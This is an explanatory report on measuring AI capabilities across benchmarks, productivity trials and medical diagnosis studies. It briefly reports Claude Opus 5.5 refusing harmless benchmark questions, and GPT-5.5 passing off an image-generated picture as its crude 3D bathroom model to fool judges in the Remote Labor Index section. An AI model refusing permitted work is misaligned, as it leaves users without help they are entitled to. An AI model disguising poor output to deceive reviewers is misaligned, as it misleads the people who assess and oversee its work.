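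After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Some rejected patches were badly written or broke other code, and some didn't fix the fault.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study was from September 2025. METR doesn't claim that models are incapable of passing such a review, and it thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. But the result shows that a score of 60% on this benchmark did not mean that a project could use 60% of the model's patches unchanged.

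### Held-out and newly written questions

These distortions are too small to explain the rise in scores on FrontierMath Tier 4. Mathematicians wrote its original 50 problems from weeks of their own research, and Epoch AI warned that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

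Epoch AI changed the test in between. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems, removed seven and left 31 unchanged. At launch, AI systems had together solved only three Tier 4 problems. Even if all three were among the 31 unchanged problems, the systems had solved under 10% of those, so faulty answers can explain only a small part of the rise.

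Contamination can't easily explain it either, because GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both did better on the problems Epoch AI kept hidden. Shortcuts are a more serious concern, since FrontierMath grades only the final answer. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but Astra's solution was close to his own.

New questions give similar evidence. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Each answer is hard to guess and is usually a number, and most problems require adapting a known method to a new case. Astra solved 49 with web access, at an average cost of under $3, and 46 without it.

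The team at first marked several more of Astra's answers as errors, then found mistakes in the specialists' solutions. Once the specialists had corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right. This is the strongest sign that Astra was not repeating leaked answers, because a model that had memorised the specialists' solutions would have repeated their mistakes.

Some specialists had used AI to help solve their problems, so the team can't entirely rule out leakage. The team also ran each agent only once in each condition, and a score of 49 out of 50 in a single run is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. The problems were already well defined, so the agents didn't have to choose a question worth answering. Choosing one is a large part of physics, and Chandra and colleagues found current agents poor at it.

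First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had experts grade whole proofs. In October, 30 reviewers graded anonymous solutions to ten problems. On its own, Astra solved seven for $36, and a scaffold built around it solved nine for $1,888. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

Scores on newly written questions can still be hard to interpret. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) present in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, is a set of 2,500 expert questions screened to exclude those that existing models could answer. That filter makes the first scores artificially low. Models miss some questions by chance, so even a model that is no better can score above zero when it tries the same questions again. Small early gains on such a benchmark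 are therefore weak evidence of progress.

### Agreement across benchmarks

If a company has only tuned its model to one test, the model's scores on unrelated tests should not rise too. Epoch AI found that models' scores on FrontierMath (mathematics) and OSWorld (computer tasks) were strongly related to their scores on programming and cybersecurity benchmarks. Models can still rank differently in a single field than on the overall Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

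This agreement makes it unlikely that the general rise comes from tricks specific to one test, but the benchmarks could still share a weakness. Nearly all of them consist of well-defined tasks that a computer can grade, and companies train their models on such tasks.

First Proof found a case where general benchmarks were misleading. On those benchmarks, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed models. But in First Proof's test, every solution from the open-weight system had major errors. The system used Kimi K3, a model from summer 2026, and reviewers considered the system generally weaker than the leading model of December 2025.

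### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. A small core program does the final check. Readers have to trust that core, but not the person or AI that wrote the proof.

A machine-checked proof avoids most of the problems with benchmark scores. It doesn't rely on an answer key that could contain errors, and it is equally valid whether the model found it on the first attempt or the thousandth. If the problem was open, the model can't have memorised a published solution, although it may have combined ideas from published work.

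Lean can't confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. When Lean divides whole numbers, for example, it rounds down, so 1/2 equals 0. A careless translation could turn a difficult conjecture into an easy one, and Lean would accept a proof of the easy one. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original conjecture, but this usually takes far less work than checking the proof.

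On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-written papers on 372 open mathematics problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

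A proof also can't show how often the system fails. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom point out that people tend to announce AI's successes in mathematics without saying how many problems it attempted. OpenAI did give a total of about 4,000 problems, so its model had results on roughly 9%. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems in advance and allowed each AI $300 per problem to settle it in Lean. Astra settled two, and the other four systems settled none. Astra's rate isn't directly comparable with the OpenAI model's, because the problems, budgets and standards of success differed.

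### The best a system can do and what a user can rely on

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group differ only in details such as names or layout. The team ran each question six times on each of 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each.

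| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 answers in a group is correct | 100% | 99.3% |
| A single answer is correct | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| All 16 answers in a group are correct | 92.4% | 63.0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to be correct. Small differences in single-try accuracy become large ones on the 16-try measure. Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind Astra on one try and 29 points behind on 16, partly because it sometimes refused harmless questions.

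If Astra's errors had been random, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row would have been about 70% (0.978^16). It did much better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Asking those questions again doesn't help, and more reasoning often doesn't either, because 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency rose by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

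The 86% doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. It also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. On the questions that people also attempted, a single person was right 91% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested whether people could answer 16 in a row, but if their errors were random, they would do so only about 21% of the time.

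Consistency matters more when answers are harder to check. A mathematician with a proof checker can run an AI system on 4,000 problems, discard the failures automatically and keep the few hundred successes, so a 9% success rate is valuable. A company that uses AI to read 10,000 invoices a month has no such check. At 98% accuracy, it would record about 200 invoices wrongly and have to reread all 10,000 to find them.

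## Randomised trials and blind comparisons with professional work

Checking and correcting AI's output takes time, which reduces what people gain by using it. Benchmarks don't measure that time because they test the AI working alone. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is also misleading, because people choose whether to use it and for what. If the most skilled programmers in a firm adopt AI first and use it only on tasks that suit it, they will finish sooner than their colleagues even if the AI contributes nothing.

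In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who may use AI, or on which tasks. The two groups then differ in participants' skill or task difficulty only by chance, and these differences shrink as the trial gets larger.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. They listed real tasks their projects needed, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

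| Source of estimate | Effect of AI on time per task | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | 39% less | 1.6x |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less | 1.6x |
| The programmers, forecast | 24% less | 1.3x |
| The programmers, after the trial | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

A forecast of no change would have been off by 19 percentage points, while the programmers' own forecast was off by 43 and the economists' by 58. The programmers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI rather than about estimating time in general. Weeks of using AI hardly changed their estimate.

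In screen recordings, programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results, which may explain why they took longer. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best, probably because they could have done those quickly by themselves. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

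The evidence for a slowdown is weaker than the evidence that the programmers overestimated the benefit. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown could be negligible, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 24% saving they expected. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help much more.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

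METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, a speedup of about 1.2x. The new recruits took 4% less time, a speedup of about 1.04x. Both confidence intervals for the change in time include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

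A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if participants withhold a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two, saving 22 of the 100 hours. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the trial will correctly measure a 5% saving on those tasks but miss 18 of the 22 hours saved.

Some programmers also failed to finish tasks for which METR had forbidden AI, which undermines the random assignment. If they abandoned the hardest ones, the remaining tasks done without AI would be unusually easy, and AI would look less useful than it is. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

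*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data to estimate how much the missing tasks and people mattered. Even with assumptions chosen to favour large gains, it put the speed-up at only about 20%. But it had to rely on the tasks that programmers submitted, so it can't rule out much larger gains on the others.

### Measured gains and staff surveys

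The 4x gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in spring 2026 is more than three times the top of METR's range. This gap matters for forecasts that use uplift as an input. Part of it probably reflects a real difference, because Anthropic's staff had newer models and more practice with them than METR's programmers did in 2025.

Another part probably comes from tasks that people would have skipped without AI. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys count all the hours these tasks would have taken by hand as time saved by AI.

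People also overestimate their gains from AI. METR examined the seven respondents to its survey who had reported gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value of their work. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

In the 2025 trial, the programmers estimated their speed at 1.25x, about 1.5 times the measured 0.84x. Dividing Anthropic's 4x by the same ratio gives about 2.7x, but there is no good reason to expect the same ratio for different people and a much larger effect. The true gain at Anthropic was plausibly well above 1.2x and well below 4x. Even an accurate figure for coding would overstate the effect on AI research as a whole, because research also depends on computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo make this point about an earlier Anthropic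 survey with a median of 2x.

### Who gains from AI at work

Other workplace studies have mostly found gains, especially for less experienced people. A study of customer-support staff by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI raised productivity by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% for novices, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The employer introduced the tool in stages rather than entirely at random, so the evidence is a little weaker than evidence from a randomised trial.

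*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The average gain was 26%, but here too most of it went to junior staff, and senior programmers who knew their code gained little or nothing. This makes METR's first result less surprising, because all of METR's programmers were senior and knew their code.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani, 2026) describes an online experiment in which 1,174 adults did a business problem-solving task with or without AI. AI improved everyone's performance, and people with less education gained most. Everyone then did another exercise without AI, and differences in education still mattered, so AI had narrowed the gap in what people could produce with it but had not made them equally skilled.

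These percentages are hard to combine because they measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity in research on AI coding assistants, with a typical study using only five. Some field experiments count lines of code or completed changes, but Becker and colleagues note that both can rise without anyone getting more done. AI may write longer code, or programmers may split the same work into more pieces. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before deciding which ones allowed AI.

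### A trial with laboratory novices

AI doesn't always help beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI group got further on many intermediate steps, which suggests a modest benefit.

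Most forecasters had expected much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. Their median forecast was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it. Superforecasters were closest, at 16% and 8%, while virologists expected 40% and 30%.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled a novice's chance of success, but it does show that the success rate with AI was far below 27%. In both this trial and METR's first one, forecasters expected AI to help people much more than it did, although forecasts of benchmark scores for the same year were mostly close or too low. Forecasters who assume that higher scores translate directly into more help for people can therefore overestimate that help even when they predict the scores accurately.

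### GDPval

Randomised trials measure what people achieve with AI. In a blind comparison, AI does a professional's task alone, and other professionals compare its work with the professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI used this approach in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, such as preparing a price quotation from a spreadsheet.

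OpenAI based its main results on 220 of the tasks, which it has published. Graders from the relevant occupation compared AI and human work, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI had little reason to favour a competitor, which makes that ranking more credible. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because graders may have recognised a model's style. Pairs of graders also agreed only 71% of the time.

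By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* But near-parity in quality does not make a professional twice as productive. Suppose someone has the AI try a task, reviews the result and redoes the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

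where M is the AI's working time, R is the time to review the result, w is the share of results that are good enough and H is the time to do the task by hand. In GDPval, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 worked 90x as fast as a person, but only 39% of its results were good enough, so the expected time was about 360 minutes and the speed-up was just 1.12x.

With the same working and review times, GPT-5.2 Pro's scores would give a speed-up of about 1.5x if only wins count as good enough, or 1.8x if ties count too. These figures don't account for the consequences of serious mistakes. Graders judged about 3% of the GPT-5 work that lost to a professional's to be catastrophic, meaning it would have been harmful or dangerously wrong in real use.

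### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) appeared in October 2025, the same month as the GDPval paper, and reported a much less favourable result. It tested AI systems on 240 freelance projects, including animations, product designs, architectural plans and data analysis. Freelancers had previously done most of these projects for clients. Human judges compared each AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best AI system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

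By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported it as 16.1% when the results came out. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The best score had risen sixfold in nine months, though the models still failed on more than four projects in five.

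The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes in how they were tested. In the first tests, AI systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two models, because it costs more to run. The newer set-up is closer to how a business would use AI, so the first score probably understated what models could do in 2025.

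The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI. The AI judge ranked the models correctly, but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had produced a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the AI judge could not reliably operate the software. Vendors' claims that rest on AI grading therefore deserve suspicion, especially for work that is hard to inspect.

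### Why the two scores were so far apart

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Information supplied | Everything needed | Everything needed |
| Standard | At least as good as a professional's work | At least as good, and acceptable to a paying client |

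Task length is probably not the main reason for the gap. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index their success did not fall as projects got longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

Scores also depend on the context a task supplies. When OpenAI shortened GDPval's instructions, GPT-5 had to work out more for itself and did worse. Brand and Burnham also describe APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work in which the relevant files are mixed with irrelevant ones. Its tasks take professionals only about two hours, but the best score was 30%, partly because its creators deliberately made the tasks hard for AI. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply the context that their tasks need, so both might overstate how well AI would do in an office, but context doesn't explain why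 their scores differ.

The acceptance standard probably explains more. A GDPval grader can prefer a flawed AI report if the professional's report is worse. On the Remote Labor Index, a video with good animation but broken sound fails as a whole, because a client could not use it. The type of output probably matters most. Models are better at text than at images, sound and design software. The index includes only work that people can judge by looking or listening, so it leaves out work such as back-end programming, which AI does well.

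Both tests exclude work that requires talking to colleagues or clients, so neither figure measures the share of jobs that AI can do. GDPval's near-parity doesn't show that AI can replace an accountant, but at most that it can produce many of the documents an accountant is asked for, given clear instructions.

### Whether to discount old trials

Trials take so long that the AI systems they test are usually out of date by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues' trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. METR (2026) notes that companies released four new leading models during its eight weeks of laboratory work, and the results came out six months later. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial of an AI assistant with 5,940 new customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, which ended in February 2024. Alibaba gave the assistant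 to all its agents the next day, which left no comparison group for testing later versions.

There is a good case for giving old results less weight. Ten of METR's programmers had a measured slowdown in one study and a measured speed-up in the next, which began only months later. Some causes of the slowdown, such as unreliable suggestions, should fade as models improve. A buyer considering GPT-6.2 Astra learns little about how it would affect working speed from a trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

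The counterargument is that better models don't automatically make people more productive. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found this for coding models, and notes that earlier field experiments compared having AI with not having it, so they can't show whether a better model helps more. Some obstacles have little to do with the model. Colleagues still have to review the code, and users have to learn what the tool can do. In the biology trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a photograph to it, though doing so might have helped them find mistakes.

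Measured speed-ups go out of date quickly, including those from trials favourable to AI. Vendors still quote an early experiment in which programmers finished a task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, but it used a simple exercise and an older tool than METR tested. The finding that people misjudge their own gains is more likely to last because it is about people, but only METR's first trial has compared estimates with measurements for the same people and tasks.

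More frequent trials would reduce the problem. METR proposes running them about twice a year, and adding another model to an existing trial adds little expense because most of the costs are fixed. It may be harder to find people willing to work without AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. The second option would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but would probably drive away even more of the keenest AI users.

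## Medical systems tested against doctors and on new hospitals' data

The usual claim about medical AI is that a system diagnoses as accurately as a doctor. Outsiders have been checking such claims for at least as long in medicine as in any other field. Some well-known systems did much worse at new hospitals than in their developers' tests. Several recent systems have matched or beaten doctors, though often on a narrower task than the headline suggested.

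### What "as accurate as a doctor" has to specify

A family doctor will miss rare cancers that a cancer specialist would recognise, so a system can outperform the family doctor but not the specialist. Doctors also do worse if they have only ten minutes and a written summary, and can't examine the patient or look anything up. Anyone claiming human-level accuracy therefore has to specify who the doctors were and the conditions they worked under.

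It also has to specify the cases and how the testers determined the right answers. A biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer, but for many conditions researchers rely on billing codes, later medical records or a vote among specialists. If the specialists' votes determine the right answer, a system trained on their past judgements has an advantage over a doctor who trained elsewhere.

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed illnesses from false alarms. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 98% accurate. Testers therefore report sensitivity, the share of ill patients the system flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag.

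Even these two figures don't tell a doctor how far to trust an alarm, because that also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a test is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, and 2% of patients have the condition. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have it, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 who don't have it. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are right, or about 15.5%. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

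sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

where s is sensitivity, c is specificity and p is the share of patients with the condition. If half the patients in a developer's test set are ill, 90% of the same system's alarms will be right.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on how much harm each error does. If missing a case does as much harm as k false alarms, an alarm is worth raising when the patient's risk exceeds 1/(k + 1). At a risk of 15.5%, a missed case has to be at least 5.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. A missed cancer is easily that much worse than a needless blood test, but perhaps not that much worse than needless surgery.

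### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the record-keeping software used in many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Developers of models that predict sepsis usually report the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, a test by outsiders on data the developer had not used. They measured an AUC of 0.63 over about 38,000 hospital stays. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds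 of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as a clue, but a doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alarm then adds little. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives scores ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

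Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital tunes it on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They set the alarm threshold separately for each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases there.

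| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's own figures for this version, 0.83 to 0.86, proved largely accurate. The new version also outperformed the old one on the same patients at each site. But at least 74% of alarms were false at every site. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

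The 60% sensitivity also overstates the share of sepsis patients the model would flag in time. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them, the model would have flagged about 42 of every 100 sepsis patients there in time.

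Hospitals can't simply copy each other's settings, because the score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alarms saved lives. The new version is clearly better than the original, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, to recommend cancer treatments. Hospitals mostly evaluated it by how often it agreed with their own doctors. Agreement was 93% for breast cancer at a hospital in Bangalore, but only 49% for colon cancer at one in South Korea.

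Both figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because the system and the doctors can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement may also be reasonable when hospitals treat different patients or when local insurance doesn't cover a drug. Showing that the system chose better treatments would have required comparing how patients fared with and without it.

In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of Watson's recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". According to the documents, this was partly because Watson had been trained on a small number of hypothetical patients instead of real ones. IBM later discontinued the product, and in 2022 it sold much of its health business. Watson's failure is little evidence about the accuracy of today's models, which work quite differently, but it shows that many hospitals can adopt a system before anyone has tested whether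 it helps patients.

### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten-year deadline passed in November 2026.

In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. A year later John Zech and colleagues found that their own pneumonia program did worse at a new hospital. Its AUC was 0.93 on X-rays from the two hospital systems that supplied its training data and 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

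This was partly because the program could identify which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34% of X-rays from one training hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.86. Testing on more X-rays from the same two hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

The evidence is much better for breast cancer screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI picked out the few scans that needed a second reader. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, but this is still a gain in a real screening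 programme. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that AI can read them alone.

Radiologists have nevertheless become more numerous and better paid. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, up 48% since 2015.

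Systems that read images accurately did not replace radiologists, for several reasons. Most systems look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors and supervising scans. Regulators and insurers also make it hard to use a system without a doctor who takes responsibility. And when reading scans becomes quicker, hospitals may order more of them.

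Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. By that narrower meaning, his prediction came partly true, since AI now matches radiologists on some specific tasks. His advice to stop training radiologists was wrong either way, and following it would have worsened today's shortage.

### Language models and difficult cases

Unlike image-reading systems, language models can take in a patient's whole history and suggest any diagnosis. Early results were mixed. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita and colleagues, 2025) combined 83 studies published up to June 2024 and found that the models were right 52% of the time on average. They did about as well as non-specialist doctors, but specialists did about 16 percentage points better. Takita and colleagues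 rated most of the studies as having a high risk of bias, and an average over models from 2023 and 2024 is weak evidence of how well the best current models perform.

Microsoft made a far stronger claim in June 2025. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the company's Diagnostic Orchestrator correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of "a group of experienced physicians".

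The full study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 published cases into a kind of interview. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file gives the answers, and invents plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. Another model judges the diagnosis. The orchestrator prompts a single language model to play five doctors, including one who argues against the leading theory and one who rejects expensive tests of little value.

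Microsoft's orchestrator achieved its headline score of 85.5% at its most accurate setting, using OpenAI's o3 model. The 21 doctors, who attempted only the 56 newest cases, averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. o3 alone scored 78.6%, so most of the lead over the doctors came from OpenAI's model. The most accurate setting ordered tests worth $7,184 per case, while the doctors' visits and tests cost $2,963. A cheaper setting cost less than the doctors, at $2,396 per case, and still scored 79.9%.

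Memorised answers can't easily explain the result. The developers did not look at the 56 newest cases until they had finished the system, and the journal published most of these cases after the models' training data ended. The orchestrator did about as well on these 56 as on the others. The automatic judge does not seem to have been too generous. Doctors regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, four of which it had graded too strictly.

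A more serious objection is that the doctors worked under unusual conditions. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. They also couldn't use search engines or any other online source, because the answers are online, whereas doctors can look things up in normal practice.

Microsoft's later study, published in Science in October 2026, addressed some of this by including doctors who could use textbooks and internet search, and a test on patients admitted through American emergency departments. The new figures are in 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

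| Cases | Doctors' aids | Microsoft's system | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 | None | 85.5% | 19.9% |
| Journal cases, 2026 | None | 83% | 22% |
| Journal cases, 2026 | Textbooks and internet search | 83% | 36% |
| Emergency admissions, 2026 | Not stated | 80% | 47% |

On the 2026 journal cases, letting doctors look things up cut the system's 61-point lead by 14 points. The objection was therefore right, but it explains less than a quarter of the gap. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) says the system is more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which matches the fairer comparison, where doctors could look things up. On emergency admissions, the ratio falls to 1.7. The newer study still did not include specialists or teams, who handle most cases this difficult.

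The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* also objected that the system might be good at finding rare diseases rather than common ones. Nori and colleagues concede that none of their patients were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false alarms. A system that suspects a rare disease in every patient with a headache could do very well on this test but cause much needless worry and testing in a family practice.

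### Real patients' records and conversations

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested OpenAI's o1 models on the records of 76 real emergency patients. They graded diagnoses at three moments between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or close to correct in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. That is a difference of about nine patients, and chance could explain much of it. But the model was old by the time the study appeared, and the physicians see cases like these every day.

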